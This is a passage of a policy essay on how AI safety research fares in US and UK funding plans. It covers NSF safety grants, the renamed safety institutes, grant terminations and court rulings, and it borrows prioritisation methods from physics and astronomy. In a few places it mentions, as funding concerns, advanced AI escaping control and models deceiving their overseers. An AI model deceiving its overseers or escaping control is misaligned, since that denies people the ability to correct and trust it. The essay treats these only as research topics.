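US budget tables do not list AI safety separately, so there is no official figure for its share of public AI funding. In 2023 NSF awarded $10.9 million under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, its first programme devoted to the safety of systems that learn from data. That was about 1.4 percent of NSF's AI spending that year, which the council put at about $797 million, including supplementary funds. NSF also funded robustness and interpretability work through its ordinary grants, which would raise the share. But part of the $10.9 million came from the philanthropic funder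 Open Philanthropy, which would lower it.

The AI Safety Institute shows that a priority may not get the budget requested for it. For 2025 the Biden administration asked Congress to roughly double NIST's core AI budget, from $41.3 million to $84.8 million, partly to pay for the institute. NIST ended up with an estimated $47.1 million. It received less than a sixth of the requested increase even though safety was then a presidential priority, a strategy in the plan and the main task of a new organization.

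Safety funding can also end because a project is complete. In 2019 the council listed DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme among the achievements under Strategy 4, which covers safety. In November 2024 it said DARPA's request for core AI had fallen by $32.8 million because five programmes were complete, including that one and Assured Autonomy, which dealt with the safety of autonomous systems. Strategy 4 had not changed, but the work under it shrank unless DARPA started equivalent programmes, which the budget tables would not show.

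### Safety money from outside the plans

The largest sums for AI safety have come through new organizations that governments created outside their research plans. One is the UK's AI Security Institute, which the country's 2021 strategy did not mention. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with backing from governments, companies and philanthropists. Another is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which chooses its own programmes and committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave.

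The institute's £240 million is more than 20 times what NSF awarded in the first round of its safety programme. This comparison overstates the UK's lead, because the institute's money covers several years and pays for staff who test companies' models as well as for research.

In the United States, some of the money went through the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose main job is looking after the country's nuclear weapons. For 2025 it requested an extra $30 million for computing infrastructure to test open-source and commercial AI systems for dangerous uses. Its core AI budget that year was an estimated $80 million, compared with NIST's $47 million. The agency has a clear interest in whether AI systems could help someone with a nuclear weapon, so its officials can defend the spending without citing a research plan.

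Money for a separate organization does not have to stay on safety, though, as the changes to the American institute illustrate.

### Seven headings or nine

If a government divides 100 units of AI research spending evenly among seven headings in its plan, each receives 14.3 units. Adding two more headings reduces each share to 11.1 units, a 22 percent cut for the original seven, even though nobody decided to cut safety research or any other strategy. To keep each heading at 14.3 units, the government would have to raise total spending to 128.6 units.

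Real budgets do not work this way, for several reasons.

Agencies receive money for programmes, not headings, and their budgets start from last year's amounts, so a new heading rarely takes money directly from an old programme. It is more likely to compete for the next increase. Some new headings also need little money. Strategy 9, on international collaboration, requires staff time, travel and perhaps a few joint grants, not an equal share of the AI budget. One project can also serve several headings without its funding being divided between them. For example, a grant to develop tests for the software in self-driving cars fits human-AI collaboration, safety and standards equally well.

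Even so, the example may describe staff time and attention fairly well, because they are harder to expand than budgets. If the people who coordinate AI research meet for two hours a month and discuss every strategy, each strategy gets about 17 minutes when there are seven and 13 when there are nine. Time spent on one strategy can't also be used for another unless officials discuss them together.

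Safety's share of the strategy pages halved between 2016 and 2023. The two added headings alone would have reduced it by only 22 percent, so most of the drop came from what the drafters chose to write. The longer list may have made those choices harder to notice.

### Goal ambiguity in federal agencies

A long list could also reduce what each unit of money achieves. In the main study on this question, Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey examined goal ambiguity in US federal agencies in 2005. Of the several types they distinguished, priority ambiguity matters most for a research plan. It is the room an agency has to decide which of its goals comes first. They measured it by counting the strategic goals and annual performance targets in each agency's planning documents. An agency with many goals and no ranking scored high.

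Chun and Rainey compared these scores with how federal employees rated their own agencies in a large government survey, on measures such as managers' effectiveness, productivity and work quality. Agencies with more ambiguous goals tended to have lower ratings after Chun and Rainey allowed for other differences between agencies. The strength of the relationship varied with the type of ambiguity and the measure of performance.

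The 2023 US research plan has nine unranked strategies and 47 topics, which is a great deal of priority ambiguity by Chun and Rainey's measure. Their finding does not carry over directly to the plan, because they studied agencies, whose employees work under their goals every day. Most researchers funded by NSF have probably never read the plan, so its ambiguity can affect them only through the officials who design the grant programmes. Even for agencies, employees' ratings may reflect morale more than results, and an agency with a difficult job may acquire both a long list of goals and unhappy staff without one causing the other.

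### Why measurable work crowds out the rest

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure the results of only some of them. In their model, paying more for measured results on one task makes the worker do more of it, but also leads the worker to put less effort into tasks the employer can't measure. A familiar example is a school that pays teachers according to test scores and finds that they spend less time encouraging curiosity or good behavior.

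In the simplest case there is one measurable task and one that nobody can measure. The best reward for each unit of measured effort is then

*s* = (*b*₁ − *k* × *b*₂) / (1 + *R*)

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and *k* is the effort that the unmeasured task loses for each extra unit on the measured one. *R* represents risk, and grows as the measure becomes noisier or the worker more averse to uncertain pay.

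If an agency's measurable task is publishing datasets, with *b*₁ = 10, *k* = 0.5 and *R* = 1, the best reward for that task would be 10 / 2 = 5 if nothing else mattered. But suppose the agency also does research on long-term safety, which nobody can score. If a little more effort on safety is worth 10, the best reward for datasets falls to (10 − 5) / 2 = 2.5. If it is worth 20, the reward falls to zero, and the agency should pay its staff a flat salary and rely on their own interest in the work. If it is worth more than 20, the agency should discourage the measurable task.

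This goes against the common recommendation, which MITRE made in its 2018 comments, to attach a target to every priority in a research plan. Officials can't measure progress on every priority equally well. They can count datasets, trained students and benchmark scores, but they have no agreed way to measure a reduction in the chance that an advanced AI system escapes control. If the countable goals get targets and the control goal gets only a vague statement, effort will probably move toward the countable goals, even if the plan has a heading for both.

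The July 2026 memorandum would strengthen such incentives. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to attach clear performance metrics to long grants and to be able to withdraw the money, and they want prizes to attract at least three private dollars for every federal one. Safety research with a commercial use would do reasonably well under these rules. Researchers studying risks from systems that do not exist yet would find it harder to show interim results or attract corporate money, although philanthropic funders might fund their work.

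Unlike the workers in this model, few agency officials are paid according to results, but budgets, promotions and praise from Congress can have similar effects. The legal scholar Eric Biber applied the idea to government in a 2009 article, arguing that an agency with several goals will systematically underperform on those that are hard to measure and conflict with its main mission. For example, agencies that manage public forests can count the timber they sell much more easily than they can measure the health of a habitat.

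Biber doubted that better instructions would usually get an agency to stop neglecting a goal. One alternative is to give the goal to an agency with no competing mission. Another is to let a second agency comment on or block the first one's decisions, as when US wildlife agencies review federal projects that could harm endangered species. For AI research, this would favor a separate safety body over a safety heading in a plan that agencies with other missions carry out. But a separate body can lose influence over the agencies it is supposed to check, and it can be easier to cut than a task spread across all of them.

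### When new policies outrun the staff

Overload may affect whole governments as well as single agencies. The political scientist Christoph Knill, who worked on policy accumulation with Adam and colleagues, has since examined whether governments expand their administrations to keep up with new policies. Goltings (2026) reports in *When policies pile up* that Knill's team found both social and environmental policies accumulating in all 25 countries it studied. In Scandinavia, new policies usually came with enough capacity to carry them out, while in Italy and France they tended to outgrow it.

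In a 2024 article, Xavier Fernández-i-Marín, Knill, Christina Steinbacher and Yves Steinebach analysed the gap between the number of policies to be implemented and the capacity to implement them in 21 countries over more than 40 years. The gap was smaller where policymakers had to bear some of the burden of implementation, and where implementing officials could easily make their concerns heard.

The US research plan meets one of these conditions. Agency staff write it, so the people who run programmes can object to a heading they could not carry out. But a heading does not require them to do anything, so they have no reason to object. The plan does not meet the other condition, that those who add a priority bear some of its cost. If OSTP had to find staff or money from its small budget for each heading it added, the list would almost certainly be shorter.

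Knill, Steinebach and Dionys Zink have described how overloaded offices practise triage, postponing or neglecting some tasks to keep up with others. In this way, lower-level officials quietly change the priorities. Which tasks they neglect depends on who would complain and which tasks have deadlines. A safety strategy without a deadline, a client or a statute that specifies the work would be easy to put off.

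Knill is currently studying how one crisis takes attention from other subjects. His team found that governments paid less attention to climate change while they were dealing with COVID-19. The White House's shift to AI for science looks a little like this, since the safety items disappeared from the budget memorandum in the same year that the Genesis Mission became a central priority. But two memoranda are not enough to show that one change caused the other, and Kratsios and Vought had their own argument for leaving AI research to industry.

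Most of this evidence comes from policies that someone must enforce, such as limits on pollution. Doubling the number of rules doubles an inspector's work, but a programme officer with twice as many priorities may fund the same number of grants and describe them in more ways. I therefore expect a long list of research priorities to do much less harm than a long list of regulations, and to do most of that harm by hiding choices rather than by overloading staff.

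### The case for a long list

A government that drops research priorities has to know which ones it will not need, which is very hard. Suppose it can put 100 units into a single approach to AI safety with a 30 percent chance of success, or 25 units into each of four approaches with a 12 percent chance each. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent (1 − 0.88⁴), so spreading the money gives a better chance of success even though each project is less likely to succeed.

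The result depends on the assumption that a quarter of the money buys more than a quarter of the chance of success. If a project needs at least 40 units to achieve anything, then splitting the money four ways guarantees failure, and the government should fund two projects instead. The assumption usually holds for basic theory and small experiments, but not for research that requires training large models. A long list therefore makes more sense for a field in its early years, when most of the work is cheap, than for one that needs expensive computing.

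Keeping a subject on the list also takes little effort and preserves the option of funding it later. If the 2023 drafters had kept the 2016 passage on confinement and self-monitoring, officials would have had a starting point in the plan when the Trump administration called for research on controlling AI.

A long list of priorities can also bring in money from more agencies. The National AI Research Institutes, which NSF leads, received $118.5 million in 2023, including $40 million from the Department of Agriculture. The department mainly funds research on crops and food, so it would have had less reason to join a programme that covered only machine learning. Its contribution fell to $8 million the next year, and the institutes' total fell to $69 million. Research awards often come in uneven amounts, so the drop may not mean that the department was less committed.

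Headings in a priority list can also protect officials. A programme officer who wants to fund research on how AI systems might deceive their overseers will have to justify the choice to a division director, an inspector general or a member of Congress. The officer can defend it by citing Strategy 4 of the national plan, even if no money has been assigned to that strategy. In 2024 the Energy Department explained part of a $28.8 million increase in its AI request as core research for trustworthy AI, a phrase that the Biden administration's priorities made easy to defend.

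Work can get the same protection even when it has little to do with the heading it is listed under. In that year's budget report, under a priority on trustworthy AI that protects people's rights and safety, agencies listed an institute developing AI for future mobile phone networks. The entry is not wrong, because the institute's research includes privacy, but it is not the kind of work an advocate of AI safety would have had in mind.

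The protection also depends on who chooses the grants. The July 2026 memorandum asks agencies to give programme officers more discretion, and to map important problems that their grants neglect instead of relying on past funding patterns. An officer could use such a map to argue for safety research even though the memorandum omits it. But Kovac reports that the White House budget office has proposed rules that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, decide which proposals receive federal money. Under those rules an officer could still cite Strategy 4, but would have to persuade an appointee that a heading from the previous administration's plan was a good reason to spend the money.

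## Cases in which research priorities were ended or forced to compete

An official who defends a grant by citing a national plan is relying on that plan to outlast the government that wrote it. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has shown how quickly a new government can end its predecessor's priorities. Physicists and astronomers have worked for decades under procedures that make them choose between projects they would all like to build. Both cases are evidence against the claim that priorities only accumulate, but they differ in who decides, who loses, which work continues and whether other work benefits.

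### The revoked AI order

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, gave federal agencies dozens of tasks on AI safety. Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report large training runs and safety test results. He told NIST to write testing guidelines and NSF to launch the pilot of the National AI Research Resource.

Biden's AI order was less than 15 months old when President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, without needing anyone's agreement. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it 59th of 78 revocations, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening statement, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and regulation, but does not mention AI.

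Revoking the order ended Biden's instructions but did not undo what agencies had already done under them. Three days later, Trump issued a second order to begin that process, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31. Three of his advisers were to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order, and agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of AI dominance, as far as the law allowed. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers were to write what became the AI Action Plan.

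Only some of the work continued. The reporting requirement ended, so officials lost a legal right to learn about the most powerful models before release. The budget office replaced both memoranda in April 2025, but agencies kept their chief AI officers and still had to test and monitor "high-impact" uses of AI. NSF continued the computing pilot. The AI Safety Institute survived the first day because, as The Conference Board noted at the time, it had a separate legal foundation, but its future was uncertain.

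Other AI priorities gained support. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a White House website, lists nine more orders after January 2025, on subjects such as exports, data centres, education and AI for science. The latest, from June 2026, concerns "advanced AI innovation and security". One Biden priority also continued under a new name. Trump at first kept Biden's order easing construction of data centres on federal land, then replaced it in July 2025 with his own order on data centre permits.

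The review of actions taken under Biden's AI order did not cover the national research plan, because the council had published the 2023 edition five months before Biden signed the order. Trump ended the government's most important AI safety instruction in a day, but "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems" is still a heading in the plan.

### The renamed safety institutes

The US AI Safety Institute nearly kept "safety" in its name when it was renamed in 2025. On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced its present name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that officials had used national security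 as cover for censorship and regulation.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop judged the centre's primary role "more or less the same", since it would still test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses and be the industry's main contact in government. NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay inside NIST and work with companies on testing and research. Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition.

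Both views are partly right, because Lutnick kept the tasks but changed the test for which risks deserve attention. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he wanted evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. That test suits work on weapons and hacking much better than research on loss of control, because nobody can demonstrate in advance that a future system will resist its operators, and finding out requires early testing. The Action Plan softened this a month later by naming CAISI as a partner in research on interpretability and control.

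CAISI's work since then fits the narrower description. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, and in early 2026 it turned to security and standards for AI agents.

CAISI's future is unsettled because no law protects it. In February 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators proposed one, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The same four had sponsored a bill in 2024 to put the AI Safety Institute into law. The 2026 bill would give CAISI 17 functions, including adversarial testing, detection of AI-generated content, a list of occupations that should have priority for training, and safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. None of the 17 mentions safety by name or keeping AI systems under human control. If Congress passed the bill, a future commerce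 secretary could not abolish the centre alone, but the centre's narrower mission would also be fixed in law.

In Britain, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse of AI, run jointly with the Home Office. The change hurt researchers who worked on bias. Work on severe risks continued, and then grew when the institute launched a fund for outside alignment research five months after the renaming.

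In both Britain and the United States, one minister could make the change without a vote. Both ministers moved their institutes toward national security and away from social harms, which is conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. The British institute clearly gained from the change, but there is too little evidence to say whether the American one did.

### NSF's terminated grants

NSF went further than renaming. In mid-April 2025 it disbanded 12 of its scientific advisory committees and kept five that were required by law, according to *Washington Update* (2025), a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. That same week, NSF terminated more than 400 grants. By March 2026 it had terminated about 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). The agency's budget was about $9 billion.

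In a statement of priorities dated April 18, NSF (2025) said it had terminated awards on subjects including diversity, environmental justice and misinformation because they no longer matched its priorities. It refused appeals on the grounds that it had not accused the researchers of doing anything wrong, so there was nothing to dispute. Programmes that Congress had mandated would continue.

The losses affected projects that had already hired staff. Michigan Public (2025) described one at the University of California, Irvine, with a grant of about $1.5 million a year to make the geosciences more inclusive. Its staff faced layoffs, and organizers were scrambling to support students over the summer.

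None of the subjects NSF named covers technical AI safety research, but NSF said it would no longer support research meant to combat misinformation where that could infringe on protected speech. That rule probably applies to some work on AI-generated falsehoods that many researchers would count as part of trustworthy AI.

### What the courts protected

Researchers sued, and the rulings so far protect some individual awards much better than they protect priorities.

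A federal court in northern California ordered NSF on June 23, 2025, to restore grants to University of California researchers. NSF reinstated 114 awards within a week. It suspended other grants on July 30, and the court overturned those suspensions too, ruling that an indefinite suspension counted as a termination.

Much of that protection rested on a procedural argument that NSF had sent form letters without explaining each decision. It weakened in August 2025, when the Supreme Court temporarily let similar terminations at the National Institutes of Health stand. The law firm Crowell noted that the justices left intact a ruling against the guidance behind those terminations. According to the Justice Department's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Ninth Circuit appeals court concluded in 2026 that complaints about form letters probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which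 handles disputes over money the government owes.

The same problem slowed a separate suit by physics teachers and other groups. Judge Jia Cobb found in September 2025 that her court lacked jurisdiction to restore the grants temporarily and that the groups had not shown irreparable harm, according to Higher Ed Dive. She let part of the case proceed in March 2026, and both sides filed for summary judgment that summer, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*.

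The Ninth Circuit upheld the lower court's order for grants that agencies had ended under Trump's orders on diversity, because the terminations probably violated the First Amendment. It accepted that a government may choose which programmes to fund, but held that agencies had ended individual grants inside existing programmes because of the researchers' perceived views.

The Justice Department has a serious reply that applies to research priorities in general. If officials may favor a subject when they award grants, it argues, their successors may disfavor it. Agencies must prefer some projects to others when they run a competition, and NSF funds about 10,000 of the 50,000 proposals it receives each year. New presidents always bring new priorities, and Biden too had told agencies to end or restrict some grants that carried conditions from Trump's first term. About $59 million remained on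 the NSF and humanities grants at issue. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but it isn't binding on the rest of the country.

The ruling most relevant to research plans came from a federal court in Massachusetts, which held on July 17 that agencies may not end a grant because it conflicts with priorities they set after awarding it (Hontos, Gillespie and Ashley 2026, *Court Declares Unlawful Federal Grant Terminations*). The court reasoned that a recipient cannot knowingly accept a condition that the agency may later rewrite. The court restored no grants, and agencies may still change their priorities for future awards. The government could appeal, and the budget office has proposed changing the regulation.

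An agency's freedom to make no new awards matters more than the protection existing grants have against termination. Suppose a field has 40 four-year grants, ten of which end each year. If the agency makes no new awards, 30 are left after one year, 20 after two and none after four. A president who started on the first day in office could end the agency's funding for the field within one term without terminating a grant.

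### Who gained at NSF

Ending a research program frees money but does not determine where it goes, and being a priority has protected AI only in the sense that other fields faced deeper cuts. In May 2025 the White House said its 2026 request kept AI and quantum research at current levels while cutting other fields. The council's later tables show NSF's core AI funding falling by a quarter in the same request, probably because the tables and the White House statement used different definitions or baselines. For 2027 the administration proposed cutting NSF's AI research by 32 percent and quantum research by 37 percent, according to AIP, after NSF had given both its highest rank.

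Researchers outside the favored areas were affected by the change even where total funding did not fall. NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal 2025, but it made about 20 percent fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

The clearest winner was NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which turns research into products. *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* (Widder, 2026) compares NSF's research account in 2024 and 2026, which totaled $7.18 billion in both years. TIP's funding rose from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16 percent. Funding fell 40 percent for the social sciences and 27 percent for biology.

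| Part of NSF's research account | Share in 2024 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **TIP** | 9% | 13% |
| **Six older directorates** | 75% | 63% |
| **Everything else** | 16% | 25% |

(The shares, which follow from Widder's figures, are rounded.)

This is reprioritization in the strict sense, because the total was fixed and TIP gained while the older directorates lost. But TIP's gain accounts for only about a third of their losses. Widder traces most of the rest to cross-cutting activities, administration and polar programmes. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, but all six fell further. One of them is the computing directorate, which ran NSF's first programme on the safety of learning systems.

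Eos describes a memo of June 18, 2026, that cut one unit of NSF's mathematics and physical sciences directorate by 30 percent for the rest of the fiscal year and told programme managers not to inform researchers. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) cites reports that insiders suspected NSF of freeing more than $1 billion for a commercialization initiative that Congress had never funded. A month before the memo, NSF had announced that it would put $1.5 billion over ten years into independent research teams (Buntz 2026, *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough‘*), but nobody has shown that the cuts paid for it.

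In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (September 2026), Stone, who was running NSF, announced that the agency was consolidating its funding opportunities. Stone presented this as a portfolio approach in line with the White House's budget memorandum. Merging grant calls ends programmes with much less conflict than terminating grants, because nobody loses money already promised.

| | Biden's AI order | Safety institutes | NSF grants |
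|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decided** | The president | One minister in each country | NSF's leaders, under presidential orders |
| **Who lost** | Officials who had received developers' safety reports | Researchers on bias and other social harms | Holders of about 1,600 grants |
| **What survived** | The institute, the computing pilot and revised rules for agencies' own AI | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Programmes that Congress required |
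| **What gained** | Orders on exports, data centres and AI for science | Work on crime, cybersecurity and foreign AI | No direct gainer; TIP grew later |

### How particle physicists rank their projects

US particle physics has a procedure that requires its researchers to choose among priorities. The field depends on a few very expensive machines, and almost all its federal money comes from the Energy Department and NSF. Physicists also remember the loss of the Superconducting Super Collider, which Congress cancelled in 1993 after the government had spent about $2 billion on it.

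About once a decade, physicists spend a year or more collecting proposals in a community exercise called Snowmass. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation then appoint the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel, or P5, and tell it which budgets to assume. The panel estimates costs, holds public meetings and recommends which projects to build, delay or drop under each budget.

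In 2014 the agencies gave P5 two constrained budgets and one without a limit. Both constrained budgets stayed flat for three years before growing. The lower one started at the 2013 level and grew by 2 percent a year, and the higher one started at the president's 2014 request and grew by 3 percent a year. Over the decade they differed by about $540 million, or 7 percent. The panel recommended building the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, under the higher budget but not under the lower.

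The panel's report, *Building for Discovery*, also recommended that the Energy Department reassess its Muon Accelerator Program, move the generally useful parts into other accelerator research, and talk to foreign partners about ending a related experiment in Britain early. The department wound the programme down over the next few years. This hurt people who had built careers on muon accelerators and benefited the projects the panel had prioritised, including a large neutrino experiment and upgrades to the Large Hadron Collider in Europe.

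The Energy Department's particle physics budget grew 52 percent, from $766 million in 2015 to about $1.17 billion in 2023, which was above the higher of the 2014 budgets. Physicists most often cite this growth as evidence that ranking works, and many credit it to a united community with a credible plan. But the department's whole science office grew 60 percent over the same years, from about $5.1 billion to $8.1 billion. Ranking may have protected particle physics from cuts, but the totals don't show that it increased the field's share.

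In 2023 the next P5 recommended research toward a collider that might use muons, so the field had to rebuild expertise it had lost when it dropped the muon programme nine years earlier.

The 2023 P5 panel again worked with two budgets, one that grew by 2 percent a year and one that followed the higher levels Congress had authorized in 2022 and then grew by 3 percent. The panel ranked five large new projects and put first CMB-S4, a set of telescopes to study the afterglow of the Big Bang. The physicists had done everything the procedure required, but the agencies made the final decision, and in May 2025 the Energy Department and NSF withdrew their support for CMB-S4. A few months later the Energy Department abolished the advisory committee that P5 reported to, along with five others, and replaced them with a single committee for all its science.

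### Decision rules in astronomy

Astronomers have ranked their projects about every ten years since the 1960s, through surveys by the National Academies, a nonprofit body that advises the government. In 2008, Congress required NASA to ask the Academies to recommend priorities for the coming decade, with independent estimates of mission costs. The Academies must also identify events, such as large cost increases or new discoveries, that would justify reopening the ranking. The National AI Initiative Act does not require a ranking, independent cost estimates, or criteria for reopening priorities.

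The surveys' most useful device is the decision rule, which sets out in advance what should happen if money falls short. Under the 2011 survey of planetary science, NASA was to respond to cuts by first shrinking or delaying its largest missions. It was to touch the smaller mission lines only if that was not enough, and to protect research grants throughout. An official facing a cut could therefore follow an order that the field had agreed on before anyone knew who would lose funding.

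The surveys have also dropped projects. Two earlier surveys had supported the Space Interferometry Mission, which would have measured the positions of stars very precisely. The 2010 astronomy survey left it out, and NASA ended the project that year after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. The same survey ranked an infrared telescope, now called the Roman Space Telescope, first among its large space missions. The first Trump administration proposed cancelling that telescope in three successive budgets, and Congress funded it each time. Two lower-ranked projects, for gravitational waves and X-rays, stopped being joint missions when NASA ran short of money, and Europe continued with its own versions.

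The 2010 survey warned NSF that under a flat budget it could start nothing new in ground-based astronomy without closing something old. NSF appointed a panel to review its existing facilities under two tight budget forecasts, and in 2012 the panel recommended that NSF stop supporting six telescopes. None of them simply closed. Universities took over one, NASA paid for a new instrument on another, and the Navy came to share the cost of a third. The Energy Department paid to install the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument on a fourth, so the astronomy review had freed a telescope for a project chosen through another field's process. Green Bank, a large radio telescope in West Virginia, found private customers but still relies on NSF for part of its budget, so the savings were smaller than the panel wanted.

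Ranking projects against each other works least well when a top-ranked project becomes more expensive. The 2001 astronomy decadal survey estimated that what became the James Webb Space Telescope would cost about $1 billion, but it ended up costing about $10 billion. Webb kept its priority, at the expense of lower-ranked projects. A ranking without a cost limit can therefore protect a top-ranked project from further competition even as its cost grows.

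### Expiry dates

Time limits remove a priority unless someone acts to keep it. Around 2000, NSF ran "priority areas", including information technology research and nanotechnology, most of them planned to last about five years. When the term ended, NSF dropped the label, and the money usually stayed with the directorates that had spent it. In the US AI plan, by contrast, the labels last while the money under them comes and goes. The time limits kept NSF's list short but moved little money between fields.

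Sunset clauses set an end date for an agency or rule. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for agencies in 1976, and roughly 35 states followed, though some later dropped theirs. Texas has kept the strictest version. A commission reviews most agencies about every 12 years, and they close unless the legislature renews them. Since 1977 the legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 into others. It has renewed the large majority, often with changes.

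Renewal easily becomes routine when the beneficiaries are organized. Congress created a temporary tax credit for company research in 1981, extended it 16 times, and made it permanent in 2015. The expiry dates gave companies regular chances to lobby and made Congress discuss the credit often, but they never led Congress to end it.

### One in, two out

An offset rule requires anyone who adds something to remove something else. In Britain from 2013, a department that wanted a new regulation costing businesses £1 million a year had to find £2 million of savings from old ones. An independent committee checked the estimates.

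Ministers said they had saved businesses about £10 billion over the 2010–2015 parliament. That figure includes only what the rule covered, which excluded taxes and most European rules. A later version of the target excluded the National Living Wage, one of the most expensive new obligations of the period. Parliament abolished the target in 2023.

In 2017, Trump ordered US agencies to remove two rules for each new one. The White House reported 22 deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one in the first year, though officials counted deregulatory actions of any size but only significant new rules. Biden revoked the order on his first day in office in 2021. Trump revoked Biden's revocation on his first day back in office in 2025, in Executive Order 14148, and soon afterwards ordered agencies to remove ten rules for each new one.

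| Procedure | What it ended | What limits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Particle physics panels** | The Muon Accelerator Program | Agencies dropped the panel's top new project in 2025 |
| **Astronomy surveys** | The Space Interferometry Mission; NSF's sole support for several telescopes | Expensive winners push the losses onto lower ranks |
| **Expiry dates** | About 90 Texas agencies, including mergers | Legislatures renew most items |
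| **Offset rules** | Some British and American regulations | Officials choose what counts |

### What separates the two kinds of ending

Changes of government end research priorities faster than scientists' own reviews do. Trump revoked the AI order within a day of taking office, and NSF ended hundreds of grants within a week of changing its priorities, whereas P5 and the physicists' preparations for it take about two years. Governments also need less agreement, because they can end a programme without the consent of the researchers who lose funding. A safety programme that depends on one official's decision can therefore disappear as easily as any other.

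Priorities that end this way can return the same way, as the regulatory offset shows. Partisan swings in agency survival statistics probably work similarly. Muon research, by contrast, took nine years to return, after new results and a new panel.

A structured procedure makes it easier to say which projects will gain from a cut. The Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5) could tell muon researchers what their funding would help build instead, but NSF could not tell this to researchers whose grants it terminated. Knowing where the money will go probably helps researchers accept a cut, though physicists also have few alternatives to federal funding because nobody else will pay for a large accelerator. An AI researcher who loses a federal grant can often find work at a company, and so has less reason to support a ranking that went against them.

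Law protected priorities in both groups. The five NSF committees that survived in 2025 were backed by statute, as were the NSF programmes that continued, and astronomy's surveys continue partly because Congress requires them. Particle physics had a more respected committee, but no law protected it.

### What a national AI plan could copy

Budget scenarios would be the most valuable practice to borrow, because they force a panel to name the priorities that would lose funding. For example, a government that spends 100 units on AI research could ask a panel to divide three possible budgets.

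| | Now | If the budget falls to 90 | If it stays at 100 | If it rises to 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety research** | 5 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| **Shared computing** | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| **Research institutes** | 20 | 12 | 17 | 20 |
| **Other grants** | 50 | 50 | 50 | 53 |

With a flat budget, safety would gain three units and the institutes would lose three. The column for a smaller budget matters most, because when budgets shrink, officials usually cut whatever has the fewest defenders.

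The US plan has no budget to divide, because each agency receives its own money. But officials would not need a new law to attach scenarios to the committee's yearly proposal for a joint AI budget. They could also start with NSF alone, since its AI spending is large enough to be worth ranking and a single director controls it.

Independent cost estimates would transfer less well to AI research. A panel can approve or reject a telescope as a single expense, but most AI research consists of small grants. A panel could reduce funding for a topic but could rarely save a large sum by cancelling one item. Ranking would work better for computing facilities, testbeds and institutes, which are separate, expensive items.

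Choosing the judges is harder. Particle physicists mostly agree on what counts as good physics, even when they want different machines, but AI researchers disagree about whether advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. A panel's ranking of safety would therefore depend heavily on who sat on it. Company researchers know the most about the strongest models but have an interest in what the government studies. A panel could publish how its members divided, which would be more honest than a false consensus but give officials an excuse to ignore it. The Act already provides for a National AI Advisory Committee, and a body created by statute is at least harder to abolish than the one P5 reported to.

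Decision rules don't require a new panel or new money. The drafters of the next plan could write, for example, that if AI research funding falls, agencies should protect work on interpretability and control and cut areas that companies already fund. They could also name events that would reopen the ranking, as NASA's surveys must, because a list of AI priorities can go out of date within months. One sensible choice would be a test in which a model deceived its overseers. The rules wouldn't be binding, but they would make departures from the plan visible, and an official who cut safety first would have to explain why.

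Expiry dates are riskier for safety research than an offset rule. If every topic lapsed after three years unless someone argued for it, drafters would drop stale items more easily, but someone would have to argue for safety at each revision, and a hostile government could end it by doing nothing. An offset rule avoids that risk because old items leave only when someone proposes a new one, but drafters could count dropping a dead topic as a fair exchange for adding a live one. Neither rule could remove the subjects that Congress requires the plan to cover, so both would have to apply to individual topics.

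The Massachusetts ruling gives research priorities a new legal use. If it stands, and if the budget office does not rewrite the regulation, a later administration must judge a grant by the goals the agency had announced when it made the award. If a plan named research on controlling AI systems and a grant notice cited that plan, the two would help protect the researcher until the grant ran out, but they would not help new applicants.
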